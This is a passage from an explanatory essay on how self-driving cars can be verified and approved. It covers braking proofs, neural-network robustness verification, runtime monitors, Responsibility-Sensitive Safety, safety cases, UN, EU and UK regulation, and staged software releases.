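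Such systems could therefore help engineers with the work of proof, and perhaps let them verify larger programs. They couldn't make an undecidable problem decidable, but they might find proofs for more of the systems that engineers actually build.

A proof that took less work to produce would still depend on its model and specification. An AI system could correctly prove that the car is safe if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the car would still crash on a wet road where it can't brake that hard. The AI system might also find a way to prove the cruise control safe using the faulty model. If it wrote the specification as well, somebody would have to check that it had proved what the engineers wanted to know, because the proof checker can't do that.

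### Recognising a pedestrian

The braking proof takes the distance to the obstacle as given. In a self-driving car, a neural network may have to recognise the obstacle first. Engineers can't prove that the network recognises every pedestrian without a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

Sifakis traces the problem to how engineers build these networks. Engineers write ordinary software to meet requirements, but nobody writes a requirement for how a dog looks different from a cat. The network learns the difference from examples, as children do. Tripakis considers a network that must tell cyclists from pedestrians in new pictures. Doing this well might mean matching an ordinary adult or a practised driver, or just being no worse than the software it replaces. None of these standards gives engineers a property to prove about every picture.

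Other driving skills are also hard to specify. Sifakis reproduces a list of 28 skills that the California PATH research project proposed for self-driving cars, including obeying police officers who direct traffic and responding to work zones. To verify either of these two skills, engineers would have to translate it into statements about distances, events and the layout of the road, and Sifakis thinks this may be impossible. Waymo has had to recall its cars because of problems with both skills.

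Researchers can, however, prove narrower claims about neural networks. One common claim is *local robustness*, which means that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will change the network's answer. A 784-pixel picture of a handwritten digit has about 10³⁷⁴ versions if each pixel can be slightly darker, slightly lighter or unchanged. A proof can cover all of these versions and every shade in between.

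Many tools do this by calculating the range of values that each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes *x*, another computes 1 − *x*, and the output is their sum, which is always 1. A tool that considers only the range of each unit calculates 0.4 to 0.6 for both, so it can establish only that the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the output must exceed 0.85, the tool can't determine whether the network meets that requirement.

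The tool can then split the problem into inputs below 0.5 and inputs above 0.5. In both cases the output must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, which proves the requirement. Better tools start with tighter limits, but they still have to split hard problems into many cases, and the number of cases can double with every split.

Developers compare such tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. Each tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit, and could run for at most six hours on a set. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so teams had good reason to have their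 tools leave a problem unanswered when the result was uncertain.

The organisers usually didn't know the right answers in advance. If two tools gave different results, the one that reported a violation had to produce an input that caused it. This rule is fair, but a tool could wrongly report a proof without losing points if no other tool found a counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". VNN-COMP (2026), a competition for verification tools, announced its seventh round for July 2026. Networks that process camera images are harder to verify than those that read handwritten digits. Fremont and colleagues point out that camera images can have millions of dimensions, and they say that existing methods don't scale to systems with complex perception networks. NNV, one of the competing tools, includes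 a statistical method for larger networks, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A proof of local robustness extends the result of one passed test to similar inputs. If a network correctly labels a photograph of a pedestrian, the proof shows that it will give the same label to every picture within the chosen distance. That would rule out the kind of invisible change that made a network label a panda as a gibbon. But a photograph of another pedestrian, wearing a different coat and standing somewhere else, differs in far more pixels than such a proof allows. And if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, a proof of robustness would show only that it makes the same mistake in every similar picture.

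### Can a proof guarantee anything about a real machine?

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave. Paulson summarises the argument and replies to it in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Fetzer held that program verification was impossible in principle because it confused knowledge of abstract objects, which mathematicians gain by reasoning alone, with knowledge of the world, which requires observation. A running program is stored in a real computer's memory, so a proof about the abstract program can't guarantee what the computer will do.

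Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof tools, accepts that theorems are about models, but notes that the theorems of physics are too. Newton's laws are wrong about electrons and black holes, yet accurate enough to land a person on the moon. Paulson concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

Paulson is right that an argument is too strong if it also rules out predicting eclipses. Fetzer's point still matters for the braking car, because the proof shows that the car will stop if its brakes, sensors and computer behave as the model describes, and only observation can show whether they do. The physicist also has an advantage over the car maker, because centuries of measurements have shown where Newton's laws work and where they fail, while the car maker may have written its model of wet roads last year.

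Gerwin Klein's team has fully verified the functions of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Klein told his colleague Paulson that the team still tests code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test the verified code to measure its speed and to check that its functions are what the designers intended. A different group tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, and found bugs in its unverified parts.

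Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. Two examples are limited evidence, but they are encouraging because testers had good reason to look for such bugs. Both are programs whose correct behaviour engineers can define precisely, so we can learn little from them about how well proofs would work for a machine that has to recognise cyclists.

According to Regehr, a proof could replace testing only if engineers trusted the proof tool, the specification, and every unverified part of the system, and if the specification included everything they cared about. He imagines a robot whose software provably obeys a rule against injuring people, but whose camera can't reliably recognise them. The robot could still hurt someone even though the proof was correct.

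### Making the machine fit the model

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that a scientist tries to make a model fit an existing thing, while an engineer can also start with a model and make a thing that fits it. An astronomer has to change the model if a planet departs from its predicted orbit, but a manufacturer can throw away a new chip that gives the wrong answer.

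Car makers can take the engineer's approach to much of the braking proof and build the car to fit the model. They can choose a computer that always makes its next decision within a tenth of a second, limit the motor's acceleration to 2 metres per second squared, and reject brakes that are too weak. But they can't control the rain or stop a pedestrian from moving faster than the model allows, so for these they have to take the scientist's approach and fit the model to what is there.

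They can also restrict where the car drives, so that it only meets conditions that the model describes. Railways largely do this by keeping most other traffic off the tracks, which helps to explain why train control was a good early subject for proof. A taxi company can keep its cars off icy roads, but avoiding every street with pedestrians would leave it with few customers. Its cars also need some way to detect conditions that the model doesn't describe.

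### How to test a model

Engineers who have a proof still need tests, but they can use them to check the proof's assumptions. For the braking car, they would measure how quickly it slows on wet roads, with worn tyres, hot brakes and a full load. They would record the longest delay between two decisions while the computer is busy, since an average delay of a tenth of a second doesn't satisfy the proof's assumption. They would also check how much the measured distance to an obstacle can differ from the true distance.

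Tests can't prove these assumptions for every road, for the same reason they can't prove that the car never crashes. But it is often easier to generalise from measurements of brakes than from tests of software. If a car slows at 5.8 metres per second squared at one brake temperature and at 5.6 at a slightly higher one, engineers have good physical reasons to expect something similar in between. There are exceptions, such as the speed at which tyres begin to skim over standing water, but engineers know about this one and can test above and below it. They wouldn't know to test at 17.3 metres per second if the software contained a forgotten line of code about that speed.

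Testing assumptions individually can miss an assumption that nobody has noticed, so engineers also need to compare the model with the complete car. Fremont and colleagues made such a comparison for a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing the road. They ran more than 1,000 simulations of an autonomous car and found several dozen in which it broke a safety requirement. They then chose representative safe, unsafe and borderline cases and repeated them on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy. The track tests included several unsafe runs and one collision.

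The simulation broadly predicted which cases would be dangerous on the track, which was enough for finding faults, but the real car's path differed significantly from the simulated one. A model with errors that large would not be accurate enough for the braking proof, in which a single metre can decide whether the car hits the obstacle. If engineers found that the real car always stopped within 3 metres of where the model predicted, they could add 3 metres to the required distance and keep the proof. If they couldn't find a limit to the difference, they would have to improve the model before relying on any proof based on it.

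## How should self-driving systems be designed and approved if tests cannot settle their safety?

If engineers don't know how a car will behave in some conditions, they can keep it away from those conditions. Car makers do this when they choose the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive itself. Keeping a car off icy roads is much easier than proving that it can stop on them. Waymo adds freeways late when it opens a new city. In August 2026, it said that driverless testing on Dallas freeways was the last step before it offered those routes to the public.

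A restriction works only if the car can detect that it has left its domain and can then do something safe. Suppose the makers of the braking car allow it only on dry roads, and a shower begins during a trip. At *v* metres per second, the car starts braking *v*²/10 metres from an obstacle but needs *v*²/8 metres to stop in the wet, so it hits the obstacle whatever its speed. Slowing down beforehand lowers the impact speed (to 32 kilometres per hour from 20 metres per second, or 8 from 5) but doesn't prevent the collision. The car needs either a separate braking rule for rain or a safe way to pull over, and engineers have to check that addition as carefully as the rest of the system.

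Some hazards also occur inside the domain, such as a burst water main or a police officer directing traffic. A company can't avoid all of these by limiting where its cars drive, as it can with freeways.

### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

Engineers can also let a complex system drive while a simpler one checks it. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) describes a general form of this design, called *runtime assurance*. A trusted monitor checks the complex system's commands against a few essential requirements. If a command violates one, the monitor switches control to a simple trusted system that can keep the car safe, and switches back when the complex system has recovered.

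With a monitor, as with the safety controller that Selvaraj and colleagues verified, engineers don't have to verify the complex system. Existing tools can generate the monitor automatically if engineers can write the essential requirements in a suitable formal logic.

Sifakis and Harel warn that the monitor must detect trouble early enough for the trusted system to prevent it. In the braking proof, a car travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road needed about 36 metres to stop if it made a decision every tenth of a second. If the monitor takes another half second to react, the same formula gives about 50 metres, so a monitor designed for 36 metres would take over too late.

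The simple controller also needs a safe action to take. Braking is usually safe when there is an obstacle ahead, but it can be dangerous with a lorry close behind or on a railway crossing. And if both controllers use the same neural network to detect what is on the road, neither will detect a pedestrian the network misses. Giving the monitor its own radar would help, provided the radar doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the cameras.

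### Checking whether a proof still applies

A proof about the braking car applies on the road only while the road matches the model. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, turns a verified model into a monitor that checks the match during the drive. The monitor compares each new set of measurements with the last and calculates whether the model allows the change. The proof covers the drive so far as long as the model has allowed every change. If the model doesn't allow a change, the monitor switches control to a fallback.

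Suppose the model assumes that the brakes can slow the car by at least 6 metres per second squared. The car starts to brake at 20 metres per second, so a tenth of a second later its speed should be no more than 19.4. If the sensor reads 19.7, the brakes are slowing the car by only 3 metres per second squared, and the monitor reports that the assumption is false.

By then the car may be unable to stop in time. If it needs 67 metres to stop but began braking 36 metres from an obstacle, it will hit the obstacle at about 49 kilometres per hour. Ordinary driving wouldn't have revealed the problem earlier, because gentle braking feels much the same on a wet road as on a dry one. ModelPlex is more useful when an assumption fails gradually or well before it matters, as when a sensor slowly drifts. Engineers would do better to assume the worst tyre grip as soon as it starts to rain.

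### Explicit rules for safe driving

The braking proof covers a stationary obstacle, but most of what a car must avoid is moving, and whether a gap is safe depends on what other drivers might do. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed formal rules for what a car may assume about other road users and how it must behave. They called the rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

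The best-known rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one in front. Suppose the car behind is travelling at *v* and the car in front at *w*. The car in front may brake at up to *B*. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, might accelerate at up to *A* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The safe distance is

*v*ρ + *A*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *A*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. If *w* is zero, the formula becomes the condition for accelerating in the braking proof, with ρ in place of ε.

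With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of half a second, an *A* of 2, a *b* of 4 and a *B* of 8, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If engineers assume that their own car will brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 metres. Whoever chooses these values faces a trade-off. Cautious values leave a gap that other drivers will keep pulling into, but assuming harder braking than the car can achieve on a wet road makes the guarantee false there.

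Under this guarantee, a car that follows the rules should never *cause* a crash, but it can still be in one if somebody else breaks them.

RSS also assumes that the car knows where everything is. If its cameras miss a van, the car has no distance to put into the formula. To address this, Mobileye builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), so that each can catch what the other misses and neither needs to be nearly perfect. But this relies on the two systems failing independently, and Butler and Finelli's objection to that assumption also applies here.

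### What do the specialists want?

Joseph Sifakis and David Harel think current methods can't make autonomous systems trustworthy, yet they also call simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a whole system. These views are compatible because the first is about how to build the parts and the second is about how to check the result.

Sifakis and Harel want to build the parts of a self-driving system with a hybrid of models and machine learning, much as Tripakis does. They argue that model-based methods alone cannot handle the complexity of the road, and that systems learned end to end from data cannot be explained well enough for critical use. Traditional safety engineering relies on listing hazards and designing a response to each. Sifakis and Harel cite one list for autonomous vehicles with 176 hazards in nine categories, and doubt that any such list could be complete. They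 therefore want more of the protection to work while the car is driving.

They see no way to check the result except by running the system. Formal verification can handle components and simplified models, but not a whole car in traffic. They differ from Tripakis mainly in emphasis, putting more effort into making simulation rigorous, with a model to show which situations the tests have covered.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, had earlier called for a new engineering foundation for such systems. They argued that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, because people often can't say in advance what they want the machine to do. For example, customers of a parking robot would reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it would do next. They show persuasively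 that the problem is hard, but regulators can't use a call for a new foundation to decide what to accept in the meantime.

After finding that driving systems could pass a hard test and fail an easier one, Li and colleagues asked developers to build systems that are rational and determinate, so that testers could conclude more from each test. Their tests of merging and crossing vary four quantities: the car's speed, its distance from the point of conflict, and the distances of two other vehicles. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 tests. If the car is rational, testers need only the hardest passable gap for each speed and starting distance, which leaves 400 tests. If it is also determinate, they can always start from the greatest distance, which leaves 20. If starting faster also always means arriving sooner and at a higher speed, and braking is similarly well behaved, those 20 speeds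 cover most of the cases in between.

These properties greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but they have to come from the design, because testing can't establish that a system will never fail an easier test than one it has passed. Li and colleagues show that a system is determinate if it works out each step by the same rule from its present state and surroundings, as a car does when it always brakes at a constant rate. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system. Sifakis sees developers gradually moving from such systems towards modular ones, which would make these properties easier to guarantee.

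Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that repeatedly driving the cars and fixing the problems found may never make them safe enough, because there is a long tail of rare surprises. He wants developers to use established safety engineering, analysing hazards before driving the cars and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

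In September 2026 Waymo called the data from its driverless miles "unequivocal". Besides the overall fall in injury crashes, it reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. It also said that its driving system goes through a formal safety review before deployment, so even the company with the best record doesn't rely on miles alone to show that its system is safe.

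Much of this disagreement is about which prediction matters. Waymo points to how often its cars crash, while Koopman, like Li and colleagues, is more concerned with what the next version might do or what might happen in a new situation.

### How does a safety case work?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lets engineers combine a proof about the brakes, tests on a track and records from the road, none of which would be enough alone. The best-known standard for self-driving cars is UL 4600, first published in 2020, which Koopman helped to write. It requires the developer to make a safety case, rather than to drive a set number of miles or pass a set list of tests. It also lists many hazards and mistakes that the case has to address, and calls for an independent assessment.

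Suppose the makers of the braking car claim that, at up to 20 metres per second on the roads it may use, it will hit a stationary obstacle no more than once in a million encounters. They might support the claim like this:

| Kind of evidence | What it contributes | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A proof that the car stops if it detects the obstacle at least 70 metres away and can brake at 3 metres per second squared | A delay between decisions that is longer than the model assumes |
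| Tests | Measurements of braking on wet roads and with worn tyres | A surface that nobody tested, such as wet leaves |
| Field data | Records showing how often the car detects obstacles late and how often roads are too slippery | A move to a city with different streets or weather |
| Process | A rule that engineers repeat the proof and the tests after every update | An update that somebody wrongly judges too small to matter |

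The claim follows if late detection and slippery roads each occur in at most one in 2 million encounters. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this for late detection with 95% confidence requires 6 million encounters with no late detections.

An assessor should ask whether that count comes from the car's own log, which records when the car detected an obstacle. That may be later than when the obstacle came into view. A fallen ladder that the network detected only at 30 metres looks the same in the log as one that fell off a van 30 metres ahead. If the car turned onto another road before detecting a ladder, the log doesn't include that ladder at all. So all 6 million encounters could look fine even if the car regularly detected ladders late. People would have to check a sample of the raw recordings to find out.

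Harel and colleagues give the similar example of a delivery vehicle that drives between two posts only slightly farther apart than its width. It may have measured the gap correctly, or it may have failed to recognise one of the posts. They therefore want test equipment to report what the vehicle perceived as well as what it did.

Under UL 4600, developers should also keep checking their claims after release, using measurements called *safety performance indicators*. For the braking car, one such indicator could be the share of obstacles in a checked sample that the car detected only once they were within 70 metres. If the share rises above the limit, the claim has failed, even if nobody has crashed.

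Waymo's approach is structured similarly. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo links hazards to acceptance criteria, with indicators such as avoiding incidents, completing journeys and obeying driving rules. It treats these criteria as predicted values until deployment. This is sensible because it commits the company to comparing its predictions with what happens on the road.

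*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that each software change goes through "a rigorous release process" of simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. If so, the August 2025 release passed that process and still introduced the school-bus fault. A safety case can be well organised and still contain a false claim, particularly if nobody considered how two correct rules might conflict.

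### What do regulators require?

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical rules under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Members of the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

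According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, show that their tests and simulators are credible, and demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the cars after release and fit them with equipment that records safety data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must submit a safety case and report serious occurrences.

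Tests are therefore compulsory, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-road tests. But they don't decide the matter alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass marks than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. Draft guidance also covers confirmatory testing, which lets authorities check some of the manufacturer's claims themselves.

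This is a reasonable response to the limits of testing. A developer could tune a car to pass any fixed set of tests, but an assessor with a safety case can ask why the results should hold in other conditions. However, the manufacturer writes the case and chooses most of the evidence, so much depends on the assessor's skill and independence. The FIA, the international motoring federation, described the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

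A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the version of the rules under the 1958 agreement. Unless more than a fifth of them do, that version will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The European Union already had its own rules, adopted in 2022 and amended in March 2026 by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). They set performance requirements and tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they also require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, because driving systems are so complex. Manufacturers must also report how their cars perform in service. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds the rules' definition of safety clear, but finds it uncertain how to handle anything beyond overall accident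 statistics. A car that rarely crashes but passes stopped school buses illustrates the difficulty.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. It must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and the Act provides for monitoring after release. The Act leaves the details of the tests and evidence to later rules. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

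The United States has traditionally had no federal approval of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well a vehicle drives in traffic. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, while states decide which driverless cars may use their roads. The UN vote doesn't change this automatically. Each country that signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting the rules, but can decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

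The amount of testing needed for approval depends heavily on the safety standard. The UN rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human, and a large fleet can provide good evidence within months that it meets this standard for injuries. Sifakis wants a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible with today's AI components. Demonstrating that rate under the zero-failure rule would take 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles an hour, or 36 years of driving at 4 million miles a week. Regulators who adopted his standard would have to either approve nothing or rely almost entirely on design and analysis.

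### Releasing cars in stages

Even a careful approval may rest on a wrong prediction, so companies limit the harm by releasing cars gradually. In a new city, Waymo starts with a specialist in the car, then carries employees without one, then invites members of the public. In Houston it invited people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August, after more than 100,000 people had ridden. Waymo also brings specialists back for a new vehicle, as it did when it began driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously in 2026.

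A company can release software in the same way. Suppose an update has a fault that causes one failure every 100,000 miles, and engineers need eight weeks to notice it and repair every car, about as long as Waymo took with the school-bus fault. In a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the fault would cause about 320 failures. If the company installed the update on only 1% of its cars, the fault would cause about three.

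Releasing the update in stages takes time. Under the zero-failure rule, the company needs 300,000 miles without a failure to rule out such a fault with 95% confidence, and 1% of the fleet takes seven and a half weeks to drive that far. The company could then install the update on 10% of the cars and, in another seven and a half weeks, rule out faults ten times as rare. Fatal crashes are too rare for an early stage to reveal a change in their rate, so the company would have to watch for near misses and broken traffic rules instead.

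A stage should end only after the cars have driven a set number of miles and dealt with a set number of school buses, construction zones and other known hazards. If Waymo had tried its August 2025 release on a few cars during the school holidays, those cars would have met hardly any school buses.

Before each stage of a trial, a company needs to decide which events will stop the trial and what evidence will allow it to resume. Otherwise the company can keep extending the trial until the results look good. Suppose it requires 300,000 miles without a failure and restarts the count after each failure. A car that fails on average once per 100,000 miles has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If engineers have repaired something between attempts, the company may be justified in judging the new run separately, but the engineers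 should have to show that the repair addressed the cause of the failure.

Someone also needs the authority to enforce the rule when stopping is expensive. California could ban Waymo's cars from its freeways, but the Austin school district could only ask the company to stop.
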